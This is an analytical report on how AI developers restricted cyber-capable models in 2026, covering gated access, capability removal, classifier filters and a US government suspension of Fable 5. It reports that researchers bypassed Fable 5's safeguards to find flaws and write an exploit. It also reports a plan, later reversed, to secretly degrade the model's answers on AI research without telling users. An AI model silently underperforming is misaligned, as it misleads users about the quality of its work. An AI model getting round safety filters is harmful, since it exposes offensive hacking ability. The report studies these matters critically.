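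Much of what OpenAI restricts is its models' willingness to help with hacking, rather than their skill at it. OpenAI explained in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that it meant GPT-5.5-Cyber to be readier to help than the ordinary GPT-5.5, but not much better at hacking. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at some specialized tasks, but the general model did better in a test of finding flaws and writing them up. Restricting access this way loses OpenAI fewer sales than withholding a whole model, but a user who tricks the general model into helping may get most of the ability that the restriction protects.

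By September OpenAI had to apply this approach to a far stronger model. It rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework, meaning that with suitable tools the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in several well-protected systems without step-by-step human direction. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) nevertheless described the model as broadly deployed. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that OpenAI restricted only the dangerous features.

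### How long a gate helps defenders

Restricted access gives defenders a head start, which lasts from the day they get access until attackers can use an equally capable model without effective safeguards. The head start continues if a rival develops the same ability but also restricts access to it. OpenAI disclosed in early August, only four months after the Mythos announcement, that Astra had reached critical hacking ability in testing, but it did not sell that ability to everyone. An equally capable open-weight model would end the head start, because nobody could restrict access to it.

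Two estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind seem to conflict. The research group Epoch AI puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026). Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and writer, puts the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, December 2026).

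The two estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. Raschka uses scores that combine many skills, and a developer can nearly catch up overall while remaining well behind in one. If open models were 2.6 months behind in nine skills and 6.5 months behind in a tenth, the average lag would be about three months. Raschka also compares open models only with closed ones on public sale. Including a model such as Mythos Preview, which was more capable than anything on sale when it appeared, would have made the gap larger. The estimates are also seven weeks apart, and a strong new open model could have narrowed the gap in that time. Epoch AI's figure is more relevant to restricting access on the basis of hacking ability.

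The result also depends on whether the count starts on April 7, when the public learned of Mythos Preview, or in early June, when Anthropic began general sales of Fable 5, a related model with its riskiest uses blocked. The next table applies both lags and Anthropic's June 2 forecast that many other companies would have similar models within six to twelve months.

| Basis for the estimate | When the head start ends | Length for the first partners |
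|---|---|---|
| General lag of 3 months, counted from June | September 2026 | 5 months |
| Cyber lag of 6–7 months, counted from April | October to November 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Cyber lag of 6–7 months, counted from June | December 2026 to January 2027 | 8–9 months |
| Anthropic's forecast | December 2026 to June 2027 | 8–14 months |

These dates are rough, because the typical lag may not hold for an unusual model. Anthropic found that its models' abilities had improved 1.9 to 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as before, depending on where it divided the timeline. If open-weight developers did not speed up as much, they would take longer than usual to catch up. But attackers do not need a model as good as Mythos Preview in every respect, and Anthropic notes that many publicly available models can already find large numbers of flaws.

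Anthropic could add members at any time, but those that joined later had less time. On the second row's estimate, organisations that joined in June had four to five months instead of six to seven, and those that had to wait for the October tiers had a month at most.

Finding a flaw on the last day of the head start also doesn't help much. Under the usual rules, maintainers have up to 90 days to produce a patch, and users then have about 45 days to install it before the details become public, or about 135 days in all. Anthropic or a partner had to report a flaw by late May for this process to finish within six months of April 7, or by late June for it to finish within seven. If the patch took the average two weeks, the report could come as late as August or early September. A patch can also help attackers before users install it, because they can study it to learn what the flaw was, and Mythos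 Preview was good at turning such known flaws into attacks.

The backlog was too large to clear by those deadlines. If all 75 open-source patches counted in May came after the launch, maintainers were fixing about 12 serious flaws a week. At that rate, fixing nearly 3,900 flaws would take more than six years. Even at ten times that rate, it would take seven to eight months, longer than the head start in the second row. The rate was likely to rise as older reports reached their deadlines, and some flaws matter far more than others. Still, adding people to check and install patches would probably have helped open-source software more than giving the model to more people to look for flaws.

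### What it cost Anthropic

About 15 weeks passed between Anthropic's first wide internal use of Mythos Preview, in February, and the general release of Fable 5. Restricting access accounts for only part of that time, because the February version was an early one and some testing would have come before any release. If Anthropic would otherwise have started selling the model on April 7, the restriction caused a delay of perhaps nine weeks. A delay of the full 15 weeks would have been longer than a three-month lead over the company's closest rivals.

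The restriction mainly cost Anthropic revenue, because it gave up sales to ordinary customers and much of the partners' use was free. It did not delay Anthropic's research, because the company's own staff had the model throughout. In a survey, staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, although the company thought overall research progress had less than doubled as a result. The restriction therefore did little to slow the growth of AI abilities, and in that respect it was no substitute for a pause.

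### The outsiders' complaint

Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced cyber tools, but it had admitted only about 200 organizations. In a joint report quoted by CyberScoop, the Cloud Security Alliance and two other security groups said organizations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI. A hospital that had not been admitted could not use Mythos Preview to test its own outdated software.

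The best defence of the restricted release is that a few organisations maintain software that billions of people use. If Microsoft or the Linux developers fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people who have never heard of Mythos. The independent software developer Simon Willison, who was not among the partners, found the risks credible and thought extra time for trusted teams was "a reasonable trade-off". Fixes to shared software do not help, however, with programs that an organisation wrote for itself or with badly configured networks.

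Restricted access also raises the question of who should choose the recipients. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. A company that can decide which bank or power supplier gets better protection has a kind of power that governments usually have. Anthropic did not name the organizations it admitted in June, so outsiders could not check whether it had chosen fairly. In April, it had proposed that an independent body might eventually run such work.

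OpenAI uses published criteria to decide who gets access, but meeting them does not guarantee entry, since the company also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general. It apologized to some Daybreak members for an error that disrupted their access. Anthropic now publishes detailed requirements too, but keeps the right to withdraw access at its discretion. Someone has to make these decisions as long as access is limited, but favoritism would be easier to spot if companies published their criteria, named the members and let applicants appeal to an outside body. The US government helps review Anthropic's highest access tier, which adds an outside check but may not reassure organizations in other countries.

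### Leaks, publicity and scarce computing power

The more organizations have access, the more likely it is that one of them loses control of an account. Suppose that each has a 1 per cent chance of this in a year, an invented figure, and that the chances are independent. With 50 organizations the chance of at least one loss is about 39 per cent, and with 200 it is about 87 per cent. A stolen account is less serious than stolen parameters, because the company can notice the misuse and close the account. OpenAI requires individual members to sign in with a physical key, which makes accounts harder to steal. Anthropic limits the number of users in its two upper tiers and normally keeps records of use so that it can spot misuse. Neither company can assume that its checks will prevent all misuse, and OpenAI does not expect its own to. Restricting access can still be worthwhile if it makes attackers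 work harder and gives them less time.

Some critics suspected that calling a model too dangerous to sell was a way of advertising it. Anthropic gained from the attention, and at the launch outsiders could not check most of its claims, because more than 99 per cent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched and so secret. It published digital fingerprints of some of the secret reports so it could later prove it had not invented them. Mozilla's 271 repairs and the British institute's tests are stronger evidence, because neither depends only on Anthropic's word. They support the claim that the model was a real advance. However, the institute's finding about well-defended networks counts against the most alarming descriptions of it.

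It is harder to rule out that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone. A company short of capacity would want to limit its customers, and citing safety would look better than admitting the shortage. The free credits are some evidence against this, since such a company would normally favor customers who pay, but with only about 50 organizations in the program, Anthropic could easily cap their use.

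After June, once Fable 5 was on general sale, Anthropic had enough capacity to serve the public with a related model. It still reserved Mythos 5 and its successor, Mythos 5.1, for vetted organizations, according to the release history in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A shortage of computing power may have influenced the decision in April, but it does not explain why Anthropic kept restricting the riskiest cyber abilities after opening the rest to everyone.

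## April to August 2026: Removing or blocking abilities in Opus 4.7 and Fable 5

On April 16, 2026, nine days after it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, Anthropic put a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, on general sale. Anthropic wrote that during training it had experimented with reducing the model's hacking abilities more than its other skills. In June, with a much stronger model, Fable 5, the company instead left the dangerous abilities in place and used classifiers to keep ordinary customers from using them.

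### Did Opus 4.7 get worse at hacking?

Opus 4.7 was clearly better at programming than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, but most of its hacking scores barely changed. The programming scores in the table come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*, and the others come from Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, which goes through the model's system card.

| Share of tasks completed | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
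|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (SWE-bench Pro) | 53.4% | 64.3% | 77.8% |
| Security puzzles (Cybench) | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| Reproducing known flaws (CyberGym) | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Full attacks on an old version of Firefox | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |

Opus 4.7's programming score was about 45 per cent of the way from Opus 4.6's to Mythos Preview's. On five AI research tasks in 花叔's Chinese edition of the system card (2026), its scores were between a quarter and nearly nine-tenths of the way. If its ability to reproduce software flaws had improved as much as its programming, it would have scored about 78 per cent on CyberGym instead of 73. This five-point shortfall is the best evidence that the attempt to reduce its cyber abilities had some effect.

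This is weak evidence that the reduction worked. Anthropic had earlier reported a CyberGym score of only 67 per cent for Opus 4.6, according to hugobowne's summary of the Mythos Preview system card. Opus 4.7 scored six points higher than that, so the choice of baseline matters more than the effect in question. Cybench was too easy by then to separate the models. In the Firefox test, the share of partly successful attacks rose from 23 per cent with Opus 4.6 to 45 per cent with Opus 4.7 (35 per cent in a later run), which is hard to reconcile with a successful reduction. Opus 4.7 also did slightly worse than Opus 4.6 at designing RNA sequences, although the launch announcement mentions no attempt to weaken its biology, which suggests that a score can fall without anyone intending it.

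The clean test would be to train the same model with and without the reduction, which is very expensive for a model of this size. Without that comparison, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much the reduction weakened Opus 4.7's cyber abilities, because the model was weaker than Mythos Preview at nearly everything. Bathgate, in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*, wrote that Anthropic had "toned down" the model's cyber uses. That fairly describes the filters Anthropic put around the model, but the company claimed only to have experimented with changing the model itself.

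The filters had a much larger effect than the training. In the system card for the next model, Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported tests of both models with the default filters on and off. With the filters on, Opus 4.7's CyberGym score fell from 73.1 to 7.1 per cent and Opus 4.8's from 78.8 to 1.0 per cent, and both scored zero in the Firefox test. The filters therefore lowered Opus 4.7's CyberGym score by about 66 points, compared with perhaps five for the training. Without filters, Opus 4.8 completed 8.8 per cent of the Firefox attacks, seven times the rate of Opus 4.7, so hacking ability was rising again one model later.

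### How developers remove an ability

The launch announcement did not explain how Anthropic tried to weaken Opus 4.7. A developer can leave texts on a dangerous subject out of the training data, or use further training to remove a finished model's knowledge of the subject, which researchers call unlearning. It can also train the model to refuse requests, but this does not remove the ability. OpenAI's general cyber models, for example, could do much of what they refused to do.

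Filtering the training data has produced the best results so far. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without texts related to biological weapons. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the subject and did as well as the others on unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of such texts. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after pretraining. They could still use dangerous information, however, when a document or search result supplied it. This kind of filtering was useful to OpenAI when it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, because the company could not run its own classifiers on every copy.

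Filtering becomes more effective as models grow, at least up to the sizes that researchers have tested. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. It found that removing individual tokens from the training data reduced medical ability as much as removing whole documents, and did less harm to the model's other abilities. The largest filtered model, though far smaller than Opus 4.7, did about as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

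Other results are more modest. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Anthropic researchers filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's pretraining data. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the filtering removed about a third of the model's above-chance accuracy.

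Unlearning takes less computation because the developer does not have to repeat pretraining, but it often hides knowledge instead of erasing it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee et al., 2025) found that a little further training usually brings the knowledge back. Its remedy was to partially scramble a copy of the unlearned model's parameters, then train the copy to imitate the unlearned model's answers. In small models that had to forget a language or arithmetic, this worked as well as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80 per cent as much computation. For a frontier model, even 60 per cent of the training computation would be very expensive.

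Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried a method that falls between the two. While training a small model on Wikipedia, they steered what it learned about biology into a reserved set of parameters, then deleted those parameters. Restoring the biology took seven times as many training steps as it did after a standard unlearning method. If this worked on large models, a company could train one model, give the complete version to vetted users, and sell other customers a version without those parameters, which would actually lack the ability.

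### Finding a flaw and exploiting it take the same skill

To repair software, someone has to find a flaw, confirm that it is real and judge how serious it is. An attacker does the same and then uses the flaw to take control of the machine. Anthropic's internal OSS-Fuzz test grades models on five steps, from crashing a program to controlling what it does next. A repairer needs the first step and often wants to know whether the later ones are possible, because that determines which bugs to fix first. To remove only the attacker's part, a developer would have to remove a model's abilities from some middle step onward and leave the earlier ones intact.

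Models differ in how far along the path they get. Mythos Preview reached the last step on 12 of about 830 targets, and Opus 4.7 and 4.8 never did. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5, a later general model, found flaws about as well as Mythos but exploited them far less often. So a model can be good at finding flaws but mediocre at exploiting them, which is what a cautious developer would want.

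But Anthropic does not seem to have produced that combination by removing abilities. It wrote that it had not trained Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks and that the model's skill at them probably came from general improvement. According to Mowshowitz, Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 on two exploit tests when it had two hours, but fell behind when both had six. If so, much of the difference is in the ability to sustain long, complicated work. Customers pay for that ability in ordinary programming, so a developer could not train it out without making the product worse.

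Biology has a similar problem. Producing a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from a toxic component of snake venom. Even so, removal is more promising in biology than in hacking. Much of the knowledge needed to make a particular weapon comes from a specialized literature that a developer can leave out. Hacking draws on general programming knowledge, which no company would leave out of a model it meant to sell to programmers.

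Filters have the same problem. Anthropic's default filters for the Opus models block exploit writing but are supposed to allow the search for flaws. Yet they cut Opus 4.8's score to 1 per cent on CyberGym, a test in which a model gets a general description of a known flaw and has to produce an input that triggers it. A maintainer might do the same to confirm a bug report, so the filters block some ordinary defensive work too.

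### One model under two names

On June 9 Anthropic released a new model as Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted users. The two have the same parameters, and Anthropic says they differ in their safeguards. The partners in Project Glasswing could switch at once to Mythos 5 without the cyber filters. Anthropic also planned to give a small number of biologists a version without the biology filters but with the cyber filters still on. Anthropic charged less than half as much for either model as for Mythos Preview: $10 for a million tokens of input and $50 for a million of output.

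Fable 5's classifiers are designed to detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, as well as distillation, which means copying a model's answers on a large scale to train a competitor. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes to Opus 4.8 and the user sees a notice. If a developer's software connects directly to the model, the system blocks the request unless the developer has set up a fallback. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus was "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

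With the filters on, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's hacking tests, but nobody tried to evade the filters in those tests. Outsiders did try during a bug bounty, and found no general method of defeating them in more than 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to rule out such methods completely, and hoped to make them slow and costly enough that it would notice their use in time. Anthropic relied on these results when it put the model on general sale. Later in June, the US government took Fable 5 off the market.

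Blocking an ability also leaves it in the model, where it could be stolen, whereas successful removal would not. In the system card for the two models, Anthropic wrote that a determined and highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting at the model's unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing its parameters. The classifiers are separate systems, so a thief would not have to take them too. Anthropic did not think such states were prioritizing an attempt. But the better the model is at biology, the more a thief would gain, regardless of the filters applied to customers.

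### How many people the filters affect

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, counting every session in which any classifier sent at least one request to the weaker model. The press also reported a figure of 0.05 per cent, which could measure the same thing only if Anthropic's upper bound was a hundred times too high. That figure probably refers to the restriction on AI research alone, which by Anthropic's estimate affected about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

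The share of sessions that a filter flags can differ widely from the share of traffic it flags, because one session can contain many requests. If each request had a 0.05 per cent chance of setting off a filter, about 4.9 per cent of sessions with 100 requests would contain at least one flagged request. A programmer who leaves the model working for hours is therefore more likely to run into a filter than someone who asks one question, even if both are equally innocent.

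Anthropic admitted that the filters caught harmless requests and were stricter than it would like, but it did not give the share of flagged requests that were harmless, so neither figure is an error rate. That share must have been large. Suppose, for illustration, that one session in 1,000 came from someone with bad intentions, and that the filters flagged 5 per cent of sessions, including all of those. Then 98 per cent of the flagged sessions would belong to honest users. An average also doesn't show which users were affected. A biologist in June would have seen the notice almost every time, while a novelist might never see it.

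### Anthropic blocks nearly all of biology, then narrows the block

In earlier models, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It said it went much further with Fable 5 because it was concerned about well-resourced groups doing dangerous research and because the model was better at real scientific work. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for replacing the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for previous models.

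One experiment made the judgment harder. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan the defense of a crop against an imaginary engineered fungus. Three were plant disease specialists or worked with them, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Six teams are too few to measure the effect precisely. The task was also defensive, but a model that makes up for missing expertise in protecting crops may also do so in attacking them.

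At launch, most requests related to biology and chemistry therefore went to Opus 4.8, whatever their purpose. Anthropic explained two months later that this let everyone else have the model sooner. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) estimated that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed general release by weeks or months. The company had known the block would frustrate biologists, but thought the consequences of misuse could be catastrophic.

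The August 7 update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent in Anthropic's tests. The company had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted internal and outside experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Users could expect far fewer interruptions when they asked about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork, and doctors could get more help with clinical questions.

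In many of those 150 cases, the filter worked as intended. Anthropic continued to block virology, toxicology and molecular design because it could not reliably tell good uses from bad ones, and it warned that Fable 5 was still unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. A better classifier can stop confusing questions about blood tests with questions about pathogens, but it cannot distinguish a gene therapy researcher from someone building a weapon if both would ask for help modifying a virus in the same words. Anthropic has to find out who is asking, and it has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program to do so.

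### The limit that customers were not supposed to notice

Fable 5 also had a limit on help with frontier AI research. At launch, the limit covered work such as building pretraining systems, connecting large numbers of chips for training, and designing AI chips. The other safeguards visibly switched users to Opus. According to the original system card, this one would be invisible to users, and Fable 5 itself would keep answering, but less effectively.

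The card listed three ways of doing this. Anthropic could alter the prompt before it reached the model, use steering vectors to push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or add a small set of trained parameters that changed the model's behavior. Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organizations, and to leave the vast majority of programming work unaffected.

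The passage was in the introduction to the 319-page card, and readers noticed it within a day. On June 10 Simon Willison shared a post by Jonathon Ready that had drawn attention to it, titled *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The policy analyst Dean Ball called degrading research help without telling the user "shockingly hostile", and the technology blogger Robert Scoble said he had never seen the AI community so angry about a major release. *Behold Mythos!* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes both.

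Within 48 hours, Anthropic stopped keeping the limit secret but left it in place. Its revised system card, dated June 11, describes a classifier that sends such requests to an Opus model, as the other filters do, and tells the user. The blocked work listed in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* still includes infrastructure for training across many machines, the design of AI chips, and low-level programming for certain unusual chips.

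Secrecy had one practical advantage, since a visible block shows a competitor exactly which requests the company has flagged. But most of the harm would have fallen on honest users. A researcher who got a poor answer could not have known whether the problem was too hard for the model, the question was badly put, or Anthropic had weakened the answer. Someone comparing models for a scientific paper could have measured a degraded Fable 5 without realizing it. The harm would also have spread beyond the 0.1 per cent of organizations, because everybody else would have had to wonder whether they were among them. With a visible fallback, a customer who disagrees can at least complain or use another product.

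The limit itself also drew criticism. *Behold Mythos!* compared it to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to write programs that compete with Microsoft's own. Anthropic said it was concerned that it might speed up AI development overall, and in particular help other developers build equally risky systems without equal safeguards, though it was unsure how severe the risk was. The system card elsewhere calls the same measures "competitive use safeguards", and Anthropic's terms already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the secrecy a serious mistake. He accepted that the motive for the limit may have been partly competitive but considered it legitimate either way.

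The limit restricts what other developers can do with Anthropic's model, but Anthropic's own staff still use it for the same kind of work, so the limit does not slow the company's own AI development. The strongest rivals lose little because they have capable models of their own. Small developers without one lose more, but they are less likely to be near the frontier. The limit can therefore protect Anthropic's lead, and it may deny careless developers some help.

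### What honest users pay

Removal is the hardest of these measures for an honest user to undo. When a filter interferes with a security professional's work in Opus 4.7, Anthropic can lift it through its Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic cannot restore a skill that training has removed from the model, and the user may never learn that the skill is missing. If removal really lowered Opus 4.7's score by no more than about five points on one test, few people lost much. A removal strong enough to stop attackers would take far more away from honest users.

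The drawbacks of filtering are easier to see. After a fallback, Fable 5 stays off for the rest of the conversation unless the user selects it again, and the same material can then trigger the filter a second time. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored notes, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. Since September at the latest, Anthropic has charged for some requests that it blocks before the model writes anything, if the block concerns biology, distillation or frontier AI research. It says this discourages coordinated attacks on the safeguards and that its false alarms are rarest in those categories. Users whom the filter flags by mistake still pay for the refusal, and pay separately for the answer from Opus.

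Business customers give up some privacy as well. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability for 30 days, to detect attacks spread over many requests and to find false alarms. It has promised to log every time an employee looks at the data and not to train new models on it. A hospital or law firm that had arranged for Anthropic to keep no data cannot use the strongest models under that arrangement.

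Exemptions mainly help people who applied before they needed one. Mowshowitz understood from reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, had tried to respond to an incident using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, without the cyber exemption. He thought the company was at fault. Many organizations with smaller security teams will not have heard of the exemption program until they are under attack, when an identity check would further delay their response.

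Anthropic could limit the inconvenience in June because it had a weaker model that was good enough for most flagged requests and that it judged safe enough to answer them. This gets harder as the weaker models improve. In August, blocked biology requests went to Opus 5, while requests about offensive hacking still went to the older Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 was the first Opus model that Anthropic launched with cybersecurity, biology and distillation safeguards similar to those of Fable 5.1, so customers who switch to the cheaper model to avoid the filters will now find similar ones there.

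## June 2026: The US government takes Fable 5 off the market

On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on general sale, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout*, this was the first time a government had caused a company to suspend general access to a model. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days while rivals kept selling their models, so the episode offers some evidence of what a company loses by pausing alone.

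### From the order to the return

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred access by foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees, and gave no details of the security concern behind it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too, although the order did not require that. Its other models stayed on sale.

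Two weeks later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models.

| Dates | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9–12 | Any customer | Partners that Anthropic had vetted |
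| June 12–26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26–30 | No customers | US institutions on a government list |
| From July 1 | Any customer, with a stricter filter | The listed institutions, with other partners to follow |

### The dispute over the bypass

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code to exploit one.

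According to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), the government feared that hostile actors could do the same. Only the safeguards separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5, a model Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell openly. Anthropic had also said that someone would probably find a general way around the safeguards one day. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that officials complained the company had not taken the warning seriously. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

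Anthropic responded by giving the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic named could reproduce the exploit, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had unlocked only routine defensive work. The company had set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a minor bypass would unlock those before more dangerous ones.

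Although Anthropic ran the comparison itself, it is good evidence about the tasks in the report. It is weaker evidence about the bypass, because a test on easy flaws cannot rule out that the same method could also get a model to find hard flaws that weaker models miss. Anthropic wrote in its post that the method had exposed no ability unique to its strongest models, but it did not describe any attempt to use the method on harder targets.

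The government published even less. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. In July he told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He said that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation conducts such evaluations. Yet Anthropic says that researchers at that center tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, because strong safeguards may still be too weak for a sufficiently dangerous model, but the government has not explained what threshold it used.

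Anthropic argued that requiring every company to recall a model over one narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because no company can prevent every bypass. That would follow only if regulators ignored how dangerous the model was without its safeguards. A bypass that exposes a model with mediocre hacking skills is less of a problem than one that exposes Mythos 5, and a rule could reflect the difference.

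Dozens of security executives sided with Anthropic in an open letter that called the disputed ability a normal feature of any model that writes secure code. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, quotes one of them, Chris Wysopal of the security company Veracode, who said taking the models offline hurt defenders as well as attackers. Roytburg also describes Amazon's mixed interests, since it had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic but sold competing models. Some reports said Amazon took its findings to Anthropic before it took them to the White House, which would fit a genuine safety concern better than an attempt to harm a competitor.

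### Is using a model an export?

Export controls usually apply to goods, software and technical information that leave the country. The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

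The letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation allows the Commerce Department to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. But the order applied to every foreign person in the world, for any purpose, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

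The department had also said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the department might defend its position. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. A customer who sends Fable 5 a question sees the answer but not the model's parameters, so it is doubtful that Anthropic has released anything. The department could reply that someone who collects enough answers can train a copy of the model on them. But the same rules exempt object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes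 reconstruct the source code from it.

In a June 18 letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the law's interagency and public notice process in issuing the order, and whether models still on sale had the same ability. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that the law did not require one. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, but the department did not give up its claim to the power to impose them.

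The legal basis of such an order affects how well it works as a pause. This one stopped all sales only because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans. A company that had verified its users' nationality could have kept selling the model to Americans, including any who meant to misuse it.

### What the pause cost Anthropic

The order stopped sales, but Anthropic could continue training new models. At first, the company's foreign employees could not use either model. On June 26, Lutnick exempted them for Mythos 5. By contrast, when Anthropic itself restricted Mythos Preview, all its staff had kept access. Anthropic did not estimate in either of its statements how much research the order delayed.

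While Fable 5 was off the market, OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.5 and Chinese developers kept releasing open-weight models that rivaled Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI was the rival best placed to benefit, but when its next model, GPT-5.6, was ready on June 26, the government asked the company to limit it to a small group of approved customers. OpenAI did not release it widely until July.

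Customers could fall back on Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model before June 9. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to find every internal tool that called either suspended model, reroute or disable it, and check which foreign staff could reach the models through it. Software that automatically adopted the newest model was most exposed.

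Few American businesses seem to have left. The payments company Ramp tracks how many of its customers pay each AI company, and its figures appear in *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* and *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Another payments company, Slash, measures each AI company's share of spending on Slash cards in *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026*.

| Measure | May | June | July |
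|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses paying Anthropic (Ramp) | 41.0% | 42.4% | 43.5% |
| Businesses paying OpenAI (Ramp) | 39.6% | 39.5% | 39.7% |
| Anthropic's share of AI spending (Slash) | – | 47.6% | 67.9% |
| OpenAI's share of AI spending (Slash) | – | 49.9% | 30.0% |

Slash's totals suggest that customers did not switch to OpenAI in June and back in July in large numbers, although the companies' shares of spending moved that way. AI spending on Slash's cards fell by about 39 per cent from May to June and then more than doubled. Together, the shares and totals imply that spending on Anthropic nearly tripled in July and spending on OpenAI rose by about a quarter. Spending on OpenAI should have fallen if many customers had been moving back to Anthropic. Slash warns that a few large bills can move its figures. In a third set of data, from the software company Vercel, Anthropic kept more than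 60 per cent of spending in every month from December 2025 to July 2026, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*.

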